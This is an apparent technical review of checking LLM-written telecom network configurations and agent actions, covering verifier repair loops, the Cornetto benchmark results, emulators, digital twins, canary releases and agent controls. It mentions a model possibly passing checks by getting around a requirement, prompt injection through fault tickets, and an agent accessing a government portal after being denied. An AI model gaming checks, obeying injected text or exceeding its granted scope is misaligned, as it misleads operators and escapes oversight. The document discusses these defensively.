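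The loop keeps changing the configuration only until the checks pass, so it can leave errors that the checks don't cover. An engineer should be more suspicious of a configuration that passes after ten failed attempts than of one that passes on the first, because the model may have found a way around the requirement. To help detect this, the operator can keep some properties out of the feedback and test them only on the final version.

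### The Cornetto benchmark

*Benchmarking LLM-Driven Network Configuration Repair* (Protogeros, Asadli and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models repair networks without this feedback. It introduces Cornetto, a set of 231 broken networks with between 20 and 754 devices each. The layouts come from real networks, but software generated the configurations because operators keep their own confidential.

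The researchers defined 27 kinds of fault, such as a wrong network number for a neighbour or a deleted line in a filter. They combined these into 50 sets of up to eight faults, so that every feasible pair appears in at least one set, and added 27 sets with one fault each. They applied each of the 77 sets to a small, a medium and a large network. On average, the faults change about 50 of a scenario's roughly 16,000 lines of configuration.

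Each model received the network's layout, its configurations and the list of requirements that the faults had broken. The requirements covered which destinations each router can reach, which it must not reach, which router the traffic must pass through and how many paths should share the load. The model had to name the faulty routers, explain the faults and write replacement text for the affected lines. Batfish then simulated the repaired network and compared it with the original, fault-free one.

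Cornetto has two main scores:

fix score = requirements repaired / (requirements repaired + still broken + newly broken)

regression rate = requirements newly broken / (requirements repaired + still broken + newly broken)

Suppose the faults break 100 requirements, and a model repairs 90 of them but breaks 20 others. Its fix score is 90/120, or 75%, and its regression rate is 20/120, or about 17%. A scenario counts as fully repaired only if the model restores every broken requirement and breaks no others.

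| Model | Fix score | Regression rate | Fully repaired | Cost per scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 57.8% | 8.6% | 25.5% | $0.16 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.2% | 3.5% | 24.3% | $0.42 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 55.4% | 11.3% | 24.2% | $0.04 |
| GPT-5.1 | 45.4% | 5.3% | 22.9% | $0.11 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 47.2% | 13.9% | 18.6% | $0.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.2% | 5.4% | 17.3% | $0.28 |
| GPT-5 mini | 33.9% | 12.8% | 16.9% | $0.02 |

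The other two models, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-OSS-20B, had fix scores below 5%. GPT-OSS-20B also had the lowest regression rate, 2%, so a low regression rate may simply mean that a model repaired almost nothing.

With 231 scenarios, a 95% interval around GPT-5.2's full-repair rate of 25.5% extends nearly six percentage points either way, so the full-repair rates don't clearly separate the top four models. The models differ more in how they fail. GPT-5.2 repaired more than Claude Opus 4.5 but also did more new damage, so an operator whose network still carries most of its traffic might reasonably prefer Claude Opus 4.5.

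The most common weakness was that a model would stop too early, typically finding one genuine fault, repairing it and leaving the others. As the number of faults grew, the models found a smaller share of them, although the faults they named were slightly more likely to be real. Some repairs failed even after a correct diagnosis, so a good explanation of a fault is weak evidence that the repair is right. All the models did worse as the input grew longer.

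Removing irrelevant files didn't reliably help. Most models did better with the whole network's configuration than with only the faulty files, probably because the healthy routers' files show what the faulty ones should look like. When GPT-5 mini chose which files to read, it selected 83% of the faulty ones and its fix score rose by 5.7 points. Gemini 3 Flash selected only 68%, and its score fell by 4.7 points.

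Protogeros and colleagues conclude that automatic repair needs a loop with a verifier, but they didn't test one. Each model had one attempt, plus a retry if its answer was unreadable. If attempts succeeded independently at GPT-5.2's rate, four attempts would repair 69% of the scenarios, but a model that misses a fault once will probably miss it again. With feedback from a verifier, the model might repair more or less than 69%.

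The scores probably understate what current models can do, since the models tested date from late 2025. But the test is easier than real work in one way, because the models received an exact list of broken requirements. The researchers could produce that list by comparing the faulty network with the healthy one, whereas an operator dealing with a fault has only some alarms and complaints.

### When an LLM extends the verifier

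A verifier can't check a feature that it doesn't model. *Self-evolving network verifiers* (Protogeros, Schneider and Vanbever, 2026) cites a survey in which operators most often gave missing protocols and features as their reason for not using verifiers. Experts have to model each feature by hand, and vendors' software often differs from both the standards and the manuals.

The paper proposes having an LLM write the missing parts. A coding agent, running on Claude Opus 4.8 or Sonnet 5, edits the verifier's code. An "oracle", which is a trusted simulator or an emulated network, computes the routes for a specific configuration and set of working links. For the same case, the verifier must report that the oracle's routes are possible and that no other routes are. If either result is wrong, it becomes a counterexample, and the agent revises the code. A second agent reads the code and writes new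 tests, and the process ends when the second agent has no more tests to add.

The researchers added three features to a verifier of about 3,000 lines: dividing a large network into areas, passing routes through a central router, and running customers' private networks over shared equipment. Each feature cost $19 to $42 to add. Each finished version passed all of its 544 to 648 tests. The smaller Haiku 4.5 failed on all three features.

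The agents learned things from the counterexamples that they couldn't have learned from the standards. For example, when handling routes passed through a central router, both agents at first followed the published order of tie-breaking rules. The oracle used a different order for the router software it was modelling, so the agents changed their code to match.

The extended verifier also needs to be checked. Batfish was the reference for testing two of the three features, so the new verifier would copy any mistake in Batfish's model and still pass. The reference for the third was an emulated network running real router software, which provides better evidence, but only about that software. In half of the runs, Opus 4.8 wrote both the code and the new tests, so it could have missed the same case in both.

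Each test also covers only one configuration with one set of working links, while the verifier is supposed to give correct answers for every possible failure. New tests often exposed errors in versions that had passed all the earlier ones. Protogeros and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the test-writing agent stopped because no errors remained or because it "ran out of ideas".

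Hand-written verifiers have no proof of correctness either. Batfish's developers build small emulated networks, record how real router software behaves, and compare the results with Batfish's model every day. They also run two separately written analysis engines on the same questions and investigate any disagreement. An operator could require the same checks for a verifier that an LLM has extended. Protogeros and colleagues also suggest deliberately changing part of the verifier's code and rerunning its tests. If no result changes, the tests never exercised that part.

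Hè and Apostolaki (2026), in *Let AI Agents Translate Networks, Not Reason About Them*, propose having an LLM write most of the network model, because an error in a hand-written parser becomes a silent error in every answer. In their system, TypoNet, one agent writes logical rules about how the network behaves, and another tries to refute them with records from the network. A solver, which is conventional software, then uses the surviving rules to answer questions. The rules agreed with 97.4% of the behaviour that the researchers had held back for testing, compared with 41% without the refuting agent. That agent also caught 48 of 50 rules that the researchers had deliberately made wrong. These results are encouraging for a prototype on an emulated network, but more than one answer in 40 was still wrong, and the solver would have given those answers without indicating any uncertainty.

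It's safer to use an unproven verifier to find errors than to approve changes. If it reports a counterexample, an engineer can check the result by trying that packet or route on an emulated network, but there is nothing specific to try if it reports no violation. An operator could therefore use an extended verifier to reject configurations from the first day, and let it approve them only after a long record of agreement with real equipment.

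### Generated code

LLMs also write programs for operators, such as scripts that collect measurements or restart cells. Compilation, which translates a program into instructions for the computer, catches syntax errors and, in many languages, values of the wrong type. Python, the usual language for network scripts, does not detect most type errors until the faulty line runs. Static analysis examines code without running it and can find passwords written in the code, variables that were never assigned a value, or commands that delete files.

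Tests run the program on chosen inputs. Suppose a script queries the inventory for all cells at a site and restarts them. It passes every test that uses a real site name, but if the name is blank, the inventory returns every cell in the country. A test with a blank name would reveal this, and so would checking that the script never restarts more than ten cells, whatever the input. Engineers should write some of these tests themselves, since an LLM may omit the blank-name case from both the script and its tests.

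A generated script should first run where it can't reach the live network. *GraphCue for SDN Configuration Code Synthesis* (2025) describes a verifier that runs in a container, a sealed-off software environment, with limits on time and computing resources and a clean-up after each failed attempt.

Short, critical programs can sometimes be proved correct. The hard part is often finding a loop invariant, a statement that stays true each time the program repeats a block of code. In *Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors* (2026), an LLM proposes the invariant and a verification tool tests it. If the test fails, the LLM writes out its reasoning step by step, a second LLM translates the steps into formal logic, and the errors the tool finds in particular steps guide the next attempt. A wrong proposal wastes time but can't produce a false proof, as long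 as the tool is sound and the stated property is the right one.

### What these checks leave open

The largest remaining gap is properties that nobody has written down. Ben Houidi and Rossi (2022) identify deriving these properties as a separate challenge in *Neural language models for network configuration*. Even a short requirement can be ambiguous. "The hosts in group A should reach the hosts in group B" could mean that every host in A reaches every host in B, or that at least one reaches at least one. Brown and colleagues list two further readings.

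A verifier can also report failures that don't matter. If an engineer asks whether A can reach B, the verifier may return a counterexample packet with a forged source address, which the network should drop. Batfish reduces such results by limiting the search to source addresses that could plausibly occur at each point in the network. This makes the reports more useful, but they don't cover the excluded packets.

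The verifier's model of the equipment may be wrong. Brown and colleagues traced most of their problems to behaviour that vendors don't document, and rarely to the small differences between software versions that often get the blame. For example, a configuration may apply a route map that was never defined, and the manual doesn't specify whether the router then accepts every route or none. An LLM is likely to produce such unusual configurations more often than an engineer who copies a standard template, so its output may fall outside the cases the verifier's developers have tested.

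Checking a large network in one state is easier than checking it under every possible failure. In the 2,735-device network, Batfish took about 200 seconds to compute the routes. Repeating that computation with each of the network's 40,126 links down in turn would take about 93 days on the same laptop, and covering every pair of failed links would require about 800 million computations. Verifiers that treat link failures as unknowns in a formula can cover them all at once, but they support fewer features and can slow down sharply. One of the LLM-extended versions couldn't complete a query about single link failures in an 18-router network within 20 minutes, while another took 0.16 seconds.

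These tools also examine the network after its routes have settled. They don't model the minutes when routes are still changing, or systems outside routing. In the AT&T outage, a routing verifier wouldn't have predicted that millions of phones would overwhelm the registration systems when they all tried to reconnect.

Software can prove some properties of radio settings. Suppose cell A hands a phone to cell B when B's signal is more than 3 decibels stronger than A's, and B hands it back unless B's signal is at least 4 decibels stronger. A phone that receives B at 3.5 decibels above A meets both handover conditions, so it could bounce between the cells. A solver can find that value immediately, and the same check applies to every pair of neighbouring cells.

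Formal tools can't prove that phones will receive those signals, because reception depends on hills, buildings, the weather and where people stand, and no configuration file contains that information. A verifier can confirm that an antenna's tilt is within the permitted range and that the cell has the right neighbours, but it can't prove that a valley behind a hill will still have a signal after the antenna is tilted down by two degrees. To find that out, the operator needs a simulation built on measurements, or a cautious trial on the network itself.

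## Rehearse a change and release it in stages

A network verifier works out what routers should do from a model of their software, so it can't show what happens when the real software misbehaves. *Towards Accessible Model-Free Verification* (Krentsel, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes two such failures in Google's network. In one, a router sent an unusual but valid route announcement that crashed another vendor's routing software. In the other, timers in two vendors' equipment interacted badly, which slowed recovery from a cut link and caused tens of minutes of severe congestion.

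Running a change can expose faults like these and the effects of load and radio conditions. An operator can run the change first on a copy of the network and then on a small part of the live one.

### Simulators, emulators and digital twins

A simulator calculates how a network would behave from simplified rules. An emulator runs the equipment's own software, or something close to it, on ordinary servers. A digital twin is a model of a particular live network, kept up to date with data from that network. It can contain a simulator, an emulator or both, so it isn't necessarily precise.

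| | What it reproduces | What it costs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator | Traffic, routing or radio signals, by simplified rules | Little per device, so it can cover large networks | Vendors' bugs, and anything the rules leave out |
| Emulator | The behaviour of the equipment's software, including many bugs | Processing power and memory for every device, and minutes to start | Hardware faults, full customer load, real radio conditions |
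| Digital twin | One network's current layout, settings and measurements | The simulator or emulator inside it, plus constant data collection | Whatever that simulator or emulator misses, and anything that changed since the last update |

An emulator would probably have revealed the crash in Google's network if it had run both vendors' software and the first router had produced the same announcement. It would not have shown millions of AT&T phones trying to register at once unless someone had also simulated the phones.

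### Running the routers' own software

Krentsel and colleagues wanted to search exhaustively, as a verifier does, but without relying on a model of the routers. In 2025 they ran the verifier Batfish on 1,500 configurations from live routers, and it failed to parse any of them because each used features that Batfish doesn't support.

In their prototype, an emulator loads the configurations into the vendors' router software and can replay route announcements recorded from the live network. Once the forwarding tables stop changing, the prototype copies them into Batfish, which searches all possible packets as usual. The researchers call this "model-free" verification because Batfish no longer has to predict the tables.

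The two approaches gave different results on a line of three routers. Batfish reported that the second router couldn't reach the first, while the emulated routers could all reach one another. Batfish had ignored a line that assigned an address because another line didn't come before it, but the real software accepted either order. An LLM could easily write lines in an order that no template uses, and Batfish would then reject a working configuration.

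An emulated copy of 30 routers from the network took 12 to 17 minutes to start. After that, a configuration with millions of routes took about three minutes to settle. The operator can leave the emulator running, so testing an LLM's second attempt takes only about three minutes. The largest test ran 1,000 emulated devices on 17 servers.

Each run of the emulator shows one outcome for one set of working links. If the result depends on which message arrives first, another run may end differently, so Krentsel and colleagues suggest running several copies in parallel. Simulating the failure of each of 100 links in turn, at three minutes a link, would take five hours unless the operator paid for parallel runs. A short run would also miss bugs that appear only after a router has been running for weeks. The emulator can't show faults in the forwarding chips either, such as one the researchers saw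 in which a router's memory didn't store the expected entries.

### GraphCue's test loop

*GraphCue for SDN Configuration Code Synthesis* includes a running network in the repair loop. The system first describes the target network as a graph of devices and links and finds the most similar network among cases that already work. The LLM receives both graphs, parts of the working configuration and a list of constraints, then writes a configuration for each device and a program to run the test.

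The verifier then takes over:

1. It builds the target network in a container.
2. It applies the candidate configuration.
3. It tests whether the interfaces are up, whether neighbouring routers have formed connections, whether selected endpoints can reach each other, and whether names and addresses follow the rules.
4. It returns a pass or fail, with a report and short extracts from the logs.
5. After a failure, it removes the test network, and the agent turns the report into new instructions. A missing interface, for example, becomes an instruction to attach it.

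The loop ends when a candidate passes or the agent has used 20 attempts. Of 628 test cases, 554 passed, or 88.2%. The pass rate fell to 71.8% without the similar working case, and to 53.8% without either that case or the structured prompt. Half of the attempts took less than 6.5 seconds, and 95% took less than 9, so 20 attempts usually take only two or three minutes.

Some of the figures conflict. One result has 54% of cases passing by the fifth attempt, but another implies about 32%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's final pass rate is 88.2% in one comparison and 90.2% in another. The models date from 2024, so newer ones may need fewer attempts.

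As in other repair loops, a pass covers only what the verifier tests, so two endpoints it didn't test could still fail to reach each other. The cases also use open-source routing software, so a pass doesn't show that a Cisco or Nokia router would behave the same way.

### Configurations that nobody ran

Some studies grade a configuration by reading it. *Network Self-Configuration based on Fine-Tuned Small Language Models* (Lira, Caicedo and Da Fonseca, 2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write Cisco commands and tested it on 99 requirements. The study compared each line with Cisco's grammar and judged whether the whole output achieved its goal. The syntax was right in 57% of outputs and partly right in another 38%, and 74% achieved the goal.

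At least 17% of the outputs therefore counted as achieving the goal even though their syntax was not fully correct. Lira and colleagues acknowledge that a router would reject many of the partly correct commands. Their system includes a verifier that sends feedback to the model, but they leave validation on devices to future work.

In one of their training examples, the requirement is to enable the routing protocol OSPF on all interfaces, but the matching answer enables it only on interfaces with addresses in the range 192.168.1.0/24. The command is valid and looks reasonable. If it were run on a router with an interface outside that range, the error would be visible immediately, because that interface would be missing from the list of active OSPF interfaces.

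### Agents that test changes on a twin

An LLM can also plan the rehearsal. *Aether* (Auge, Betts and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Cisco and the Swiss operator Swisscom in which agents read a change request, write a test plan and run it on a digital twin. The twin combines Batfish with traffic simulation but doesn't yet include an emulator, so it can't reveal bugs in the routers' software.

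The researchers prepared a good and a faulty version of each of eight changes and varied the wording of the requests. The agents, which ran on GPT-4o, blocked 94% of the faulty changes. The lowest rate was 60%, for router maintenance with an error in the backup path. Such an error stays hidden while the main path works, so the plan needs a test that switches the main path off.

Only 64% of the blocked changes were faulty. The test had equal numbers of good and faulty changes, so the agents also blocked about half of the good ones. If only 5% of an operator's changes were faulty and the same rates held, fewer than one in ten blocked changes would be faulty. Engineers who see that many false alarms may start to overrule the system out of habit.

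Auge and colleagues also recreated two past incidents on a 25-router laboratory copy of an internet provider's network. In one, a router advertised a range of addresses without having routes to all of them, and half the traffic flows disappeared. The agents rejected the faulty change in every run of both incidents. But the researchers already knew which incidents to recreate.

### How closely twins match real networks

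Radio behaviour is harder to copy than routing. *Tiny-Twin* (2026) argues that a radio twin must reproduce the signals, not just average speeds, so that distortion can affect all the software that processes those signals.

*MIRAGE* (2026) takes this approach and compares its twin with a physical 5G network on one floor of a university building. The twin uses a computer model of the floor and the measured positions of two phones. One phone had a clear line to the antenna, and a conference room blocked the direct path to the other. In separate tests with known radio paths, the software's signals matched the expected ones exactly or to within one rounding step. These tests show that the software applies a given path accurately, but not that the path calculated from the floor model is correct. An operator checking whether a valley will keep its coverage needs the calculated path to be correct.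 The paper also warns that a capacity limit that keeps a phone's data speed under a cap in the twin may not do so on the physical network, because speed also depends on the radio path and the receiver.

A digital twin's average error can hide a large error in one place. *oneTwin* (2026) defines the gap between a twin and reality as the average difference between predicted and measured signal strength over a set of places. If a twin were wrong by 2 decibels in 99 places and by 30 decibels in a valley, the average error would be only 2.3 decibels.

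Regular measurements from a network can improve its digital twin. *OpenTwin* (Zhang, Hossen and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that searches for simulator settings that reproduce the network's measurements, then keeps correcting the predictions. In simulations and on real test networks, it reproduced the measurements with an error below 10%.

A close match doesn't show that the twin has the right settings, because different settings can produce similar measurements. For example, some of the system's estimates of the network's buffer size were wrong by more than 100%. Such a twin might describe today's network well and still mispredict the effect of a change that depends on buffer size.

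The system therefore attaches a range to each prediction, using a form of the conformal methods described earlier. It approves an action only if the whole range falls within the operator's safety limits. In tests with permitted rates of wrong approval from 5% to 30%, the actual rates were about a tenth of those permitted. Because of this caution, an energy-saving program achieved only about 40% of the saving possible with perfect foresight.

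A paper's "live network" may itself be simulated. In *Twin-Fidelity-Aware Resolution of Direct xApp Conflicts in Open RAN* (2026), the live network and its twin come from the same simulator, with a known error added to the twin. This setup is sensible for studying how a controller performs with an inaccurate twin, but it provides no evidence about how well twins match real networks.

An operator has to measure how closely its own twin matches the real network. *A Lightweight, Open-Source Network Digital Twin Blueprint for IoT-Edge Environments* (2026) sets out a procedure that would also suit larger networks. Before collecting data, engineers choose the measurements that matter, an acceptable error for each, and the rules for discarding failed runs. They then run the same test at the same time on the twin and the real network, and compare the spread of results. After each change to the real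 network, it would also be worth comparing the effect the twin predicted with the actual effect.

Standards for such trials are also being developed. According to *Tutorial on Closed-Loop and Application-Aware Digital Twins for Future Wireless Networks* (2026), 3GPP's specifications include a service that lets an operator's software use a digital twin to model a scenario. Operators can use it to test an energy-saving policy, such as putting extra-capacity cells to sleep, without experimenting on customers. They can also use it to analyse signalling storms, which are floods of control messages like the one that prolonged the AT&T outage.

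### Shadow mode

In shadow mode, the model receives live data, and software records its outputs without applying them. Engineers continue to run the network. Suppose the model proposes 400 changes over a month and the engineers make the same change in 360 cases. Reviewing the other 40 would show which errors the model makes on current faults, with the missing and delayed data that a laboratory test may lack. Some of the 40 may be the engineers' errors, and some of the 360 may be mistakes that both made, so a sample of the 360 needs review too.

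Shadow mode can't show what a proposal that wasn't carried out would have done to the network. This matters more for agents, because each step depends on the result of the last. If an agent proposes restarting a cell and nobody restarts it, there is no record of how the agent would have handled a cell that failed to come back. The system also needs an account without permission to change anything, because an instruction in the prompt may not prevent changes.

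### Canary release and its arithmetic

A canary release applies the change to a small part of the live network and compares the result with the rest. Before the trial begins, engineers should choose the measurements, the length of the trial and the result that will trigger a rollback. Choosing the canary cells at random from a set of similar cells makes the comparison fairer than choosing quiet ones. A fault in a quiet cell would do less harm but be harder to see.

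The size of the trial depends on the smallest problem it has to detect. Suppose 0.5% of calls normally fail during set-up, and the operator wants to detect a rise to 1.0%. The usual formula for the number of calls in each group is:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

Here *p*₁ is 0.005 and *p*₂ is 0.010. The 1.96 sets a two-sided 5% significance level, so a harmless change has a 5% chance of appearing to raise or lower the failure rate. The 0.84 sets the power, the chance of detecting a real rise of this size, at 80%. This gives 7.84 × 0.014875 / 0.000025, or about 4,700 calls in each group. The canary group would have about 47 failed calls and the comparison group about 23.

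Ten cells that each handle 100 calls an hour would reach 4,700 calls in just under five hours. Detecting a smaller rise, from 0.5% to 0.6%, would take about 86,000 calls in each group, or three and a half days. The formula is for calls that fail independently. One faulty cell can produce a run of failures, so the operator needs more calls than the formula gives, preferably from many cells.

Checking the result early and repeatedly increases false alarms. If software tests the data at five evenly spaced points and stops at the first significant difference, a harmless change has about a 14% chance of being flagged, compared with 5% with a single test. Sequential tests correct for this. An operator may also accept the extra false alarms, since an unnecessary rollback usually does less harm than a missed fault.

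Letting an LLM retry after a failed trial also raises the chance that a bad change passes. A change that doubles call failures has a 20% chance of passing the trial above. If the model submits five different versions, all equally bad, the chance that at least one passes is 67% (1 − 0.8⁵). After one or two failed canary trials, the change should go to an engineer instead of back to the model.

The effects of some changes spread beyond the canary group. The AT&T error spread from one piece of equipment to the whole network. In radio networks, new settings may push phones from the canary cells onto neighbouring cells. If those neighbours belong to the comparison group, the canary cells can look better only because the comparison cells got worse. A small trial also can't show the load that would result from changing every cell at once.

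### Why a fault in emergency calls can pass

In the AT&T outage, about one in 3,700 blocked voice calls was to an emergency centre. Repeated attempts may distort that share, so it is only a rough guide. At that rate, a canary group of 4,700 calls would contain one or two emergency calls on average, and more than a quarter of such groups would contain none.

Suppose a change makes every emergency call fail and affects nothing else. The overall failure rate would rise from 0.5% to about 0.527%. Detecting that rise with the same formula would take about 1.1 million calls in each group, and by then around 300 emergency calls would have failed. If the calls instead connected to the wrong emergency centre, they would count as successful, and this measurement would not reveal the fault, however many calls it included.

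Emergency calling needs its own test. Engineers can arrange with the emergency services to place test calls from every canary cell before and after the change, and check that each call reaches the right centre with the caller's location. The tests should include a phone without a SIM card and one from another operator, because these connect differently. A single unexplained failure should stop the release.

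### Automatic rollback, and what it can't undo

Automatic rollback restores the previous configuration when a measurement crosses its limit. The rollback software must not depend on the part of the network that the change might break. Juniper's routers, for example, can apply a configuration provisionally and return to the old one unless someone confirms the change within a set time, normally ten minutes. If the new settings cut off the engineer's access, no confirmation arrives and the router returns to the old configuration.

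Zhang, Hossen and colleagues found that a base station on their test network could report success without applying a change, so an acknowledgement doesn't prove that a command worked. In that case, a canary release would not test the change, and a rollback might leave the bad setting in place. Software should read the setting back after each step and check that the network's behaviour has changed as expected.

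Restoring an old file can also erase good changes. If one engineer changes a router at 1 a.m., another fixes a different fault on it at 2 a.m., and the system restores the file saved at midnight at 3 a.m., the 2 a.m. fix is lost. It is safer to reverse only the lines that belong to the failed change, then repeat the formal checks on the result.

Some effects remain after the settings return to normal:

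- **Lost data:** A script that deletes subscriber records needs a backup, and the backup won't include anything that changed after it was made.
- **Software upgrades:** A new version may convert a database to a format that the old version can't read.
- **Effects outside the network:** Other networks may keep using a bad route for a while after the operator withdraws it, and a phone that is switched off can't receive a corrected setting.
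- **Mass reconnection:** A rollback can itself set off a rush of returning phones, as in the AT&T outage.
- **Security keys:** Once a key has leaked, deleting the published copy doesn't make it secret again.

Engineers can sometimes make such a change reversible by dividing it into steps. To move subscribers to a new database, they can copy the records, run both databases in parallel for a week and compare their answers. They delete the old database last, and a script written by an LLM shouldn't have permission to do that by itself.

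## Limit, approve and record what agents do

A staged release tests a change that someone has already written down, but an agent decides what to change as it works. Each step can therefore pass its own check even though the steps together cut off customers.

### Why checking each step isn't enough

Suppose three agents handle a fault at site 4471. The first reads the alarms but reports the site as 4417. The second writes a correct restart plan for site 4417, and the third carries it out without a mistake. The plan passes a check against the restart procedure, but the wrong site has been restarted. Only a comparison with the original alarm would reveal the error. Ericsson uses the term "chaining effects" for errors that pass from one agent to the next, and warns that an agent may also store an error in its memory, where it can affect later jobs.

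Small error rates add up over a long job. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, it completes ten steps without an error only about 90% of the time (0.99¹⁰). This assumes that errors are independent and that the agent never corrects one.

Agents can also take far too many sequences of steps to test in advance. An agent with 20 tools can arrange ten steps in about 10 trillion ways (20¹⁰). Most of these sequences make no sense, but some steps that are sensible on their own are dangerous in combination. For example, one agent may put cell A to sleep to save energy because cell B covers the same valley. If another agent puts B to sleep at the same time because A covers the valley, the valley loses its signal.

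Agents also read text that outsiders wrote, such as a customer's complaint in a fault ticket or a device name in a log. An LLM receives its instructions and this data as one stream of text, so it may treat a sentence in a ticket as an instruction. When this makes the model act against its real instructions, it is called prompt injection. According to Ericsson, the only sure way to prevent it would be to separate instructions from data, which is impossible with LLMs, and no other defence has been highly successful. Filtering the input is still worthwhile, but the operator should assume that some harmful text will get through and limit what the agent could do as a result.

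In 2026, AI agents in several industries went beyond the scope their developers had set. TelecomTV's *Autonomous networks are one thing* mentions an agent that accessed an Australian government portal after its initial request was denied.

In September 2026, TM Forum urged operators to limit agents' authority and verify their actions as they put AI into production (Daws, *TM Forum calls for controls on telecoms AI agents*, 2026). The advice applies to a growing number of systems. By November, 20 operators held 53 Level 4 certifications, up from 15 across six operators a year earlier (TelecomTV, *Asia leads the way towards the autonomous, AI-native telco*, 2026).

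### Five limits on an agent

| Control | What it can stop | What it can't stop |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions | Actions outside the job, such as a radio agent changing a router | A harmful action that the job allows |
| Guards | Any action that breaks a written rule | Harm that no rule covers |
| Spending and rate limits | Endless loops, and one error repeated at many sites | The first error, however large |
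| Stop and handover to a person | Further actions once someone or something detects trouble | Harm that is already done or that nobody notices |
| Fallback to standard network logic | Loss of a function when the agent stops | Faults in the settings the agent leaves behind |

**Permissions.** *Network Automation and Autonomy Phase III* (2026), from the mobile operator alliance NGMN, recommends giving each agent only the access its task requires, only when it needs it, and ending that access on a timer. An agent repairing site 4471 might get a digital pass that lets it read alarms and restart cells at that site for 30 minutes. NIST, the US standards institute, says existing standards already support such narrow passes.

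The tools need to be narrow too. An agent with a tool that restarts one named cell can do much less damage than one with a general command line.

An agent can get around its limits by asking another agent with wider access to do the work. To prevent this, the second agent's software should apply the permissions of the agent that made the request. The operator Telefónica is testing agents for fraud prevention in a laboratory. Alex Harmand of Telefónica told RCR Wireless News that agents should never be "self-authorizing entities" (*Telefónica on making Open Gateway APIs agent-ready*, 2026).

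**Guards.** A guard is fixed code that checks each action before it reaches the network. Ericsson recommends guards that contain no LLM when agents act too fast for human approval, because such guards are "not corruptible". Text in a fault ticket can mislead an LLM that reviews an agent's actions, but it doesn't affect a program that compares a number with a limit.

That protects the guard from persuasion, but not from bad rules or bad data. Suppose a guard lets a cell sleep only if another active cell covers the same area. If the agent supplies the list of active cells, the guard won't catch a mistake in that list, so it should read the network's state directly. It must also handle requests for the same area one at a time. If it checks the requests for cells A and B at once, it will find both cells active and approve both.

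Engineers can test a guard on past changes before using it. If it would have blocked 2% of the good changes engineers made last year, an operator that makes 500 changes a day should expect about ten false alarms daily. The rules can also be short enough for the formal tools described earlier to prove that the code follows them.

**Spending and rate limits.** A limit of 20 changes an hour would slow an agent that repeats the same error at every site, giving engineers time to notice. The limit should cover all agents together, or ten agents could make 200 changes an hour. A spending limit can cover the costs of computing and sending out technicians. Neither limit would have prevented the AT&T outage, which began with a single piece of equipment. Rate limits can also delay recovery after a storm, when hundreds of sites need changes at once, so a named engineer needs to be able to raise the limit.

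**Stop and handover.** A person can stop an agent manually, or software can stop it when a measurement crosses a limit. NGMN warns that the system should then shut down in an orderly sequence that protects the network and saves the logs, and must not just crash. If an agent has moved half of a site's traffic to a new link, halting it there may be worse than letting it finish the step. Software that the agent can't change should also cancel its queued commands and withdraw its permissions. The engineer who takes over needs a list of what the agent has done, what it was about to do and which results it hadn't confirmed. Reversing the completed steps is a separate process, called rollback.

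**Fallback.** When an agent stops, conventional software has to take over its work. If the agent tunes handovers, for example, the base stations could use fixed, approved thresholds instead. Those thresholds may no longer suit the network if the agent has spent a year adjusting antennas, so engineers should practise the fallback regularly in a small area. Practice also maintains the skills they would need if the agent failed for a long time.

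Hassan Iftikhar, who leads data and analytics products at Ericsson, told the trade publication Capacity that an attempt to let agents make decisions autonomously in operations was "a bit of a step too far". The company had to add limits afterwards.

In October 2026, TM Forum held a hackathon in Dallas where more than 200 developers in 40 teams built and tested controls like these. TelecomTV reports that the winning team, from the IT company Infosys, showed how to track autonomous operations, stop them when they crossed set limits and refer the decision to a person. Its system also controlled spending, recorded events and monitored performance for declines. Other teams built software that searches infrastructure audit data for suspicious activity by agents.

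All of this ran in a simulated telecom environment with no customers. The participants created 196 agents and made more than 35,000 model calls under the controls. Those figures show the software could handle the activity, but an operator would also want to know how many harmful actions the controls missed and how many good ones they blocked.

### Human approval has an error rate

An engineer who approves an agent's changes can miss errors, just as any other check can. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for validating agents in drug development, treats human review as a control that needs its own tests. It lists automation bias, workload, incomplete information and badly placed approval points as reasons review may fail.

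Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount evidence against it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), summarizing earlier research, distinguishes two kinds of error that this bias causes. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, for example by approving a restart of the wrong site. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the system didn't flag it, for example when an agent's summary leaves out a disabled backup link.

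The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of suggestions marked as coming from an AI system. Participants were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort, and also when they had a more favourable attitude to AI. Labelling data is very different from reviewing network changes, so the results can't be used to estimate how many errors an operator's engineers will miss. They do suggest making changes as easy to reject as to approve, since an approval screen that requires one click to approve but a twelve-field form to reject could lead engineers to let more errors through.

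*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three user studies of people checking an agent's work. When shown a long display of the agent's steps and summaries, participants missed small errors with large effects. The researchers then designed an interface that stated the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully improve. An operator that judged the new interface only by review time or a satisfaction survey would have missed that lack of improvement.

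An agent's explanation can make review worse by increasing over-reliance, according to *Trusting the Tool*, though explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the output is easy compared with doing the task alone. For a routing change, a list of every route that would behave differently is probably more useful than an explanation of why the change is safe. Asking people to decide before they see the AI's recommendation also reduces over-reliance. For example, an engineer could use the alarms to write down the suspected site before opening the agent's plan. That step would have exposed the confusion between 4471 and 4417. Deciding first takes longer, so it suits a few important changes better than hundreds of routine ones.

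### Five hundred changes a day

If agents propose 500 changes a day and an engineer needs 10 minutes to review each one, the reviews take about 83 hours a day. If each engineer can do six hours of careful review per shift, the operator would need 14 engineers on duty every day. Cutting each review to one minute would reduce the total to just over eight hours, but few people can check a routing change that quickly.

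If 1% of the changes are wrong, or five a day, and the engineers catch 80% of them, one wrong change still reaches the network each day. The engineers see 99 good changes for every bad one, so they have little reason to expect the next one to be wrong. If hurried reviews catch only 40%, three wrong changes get through each day. These rates are invented, but an operator can work out its own.

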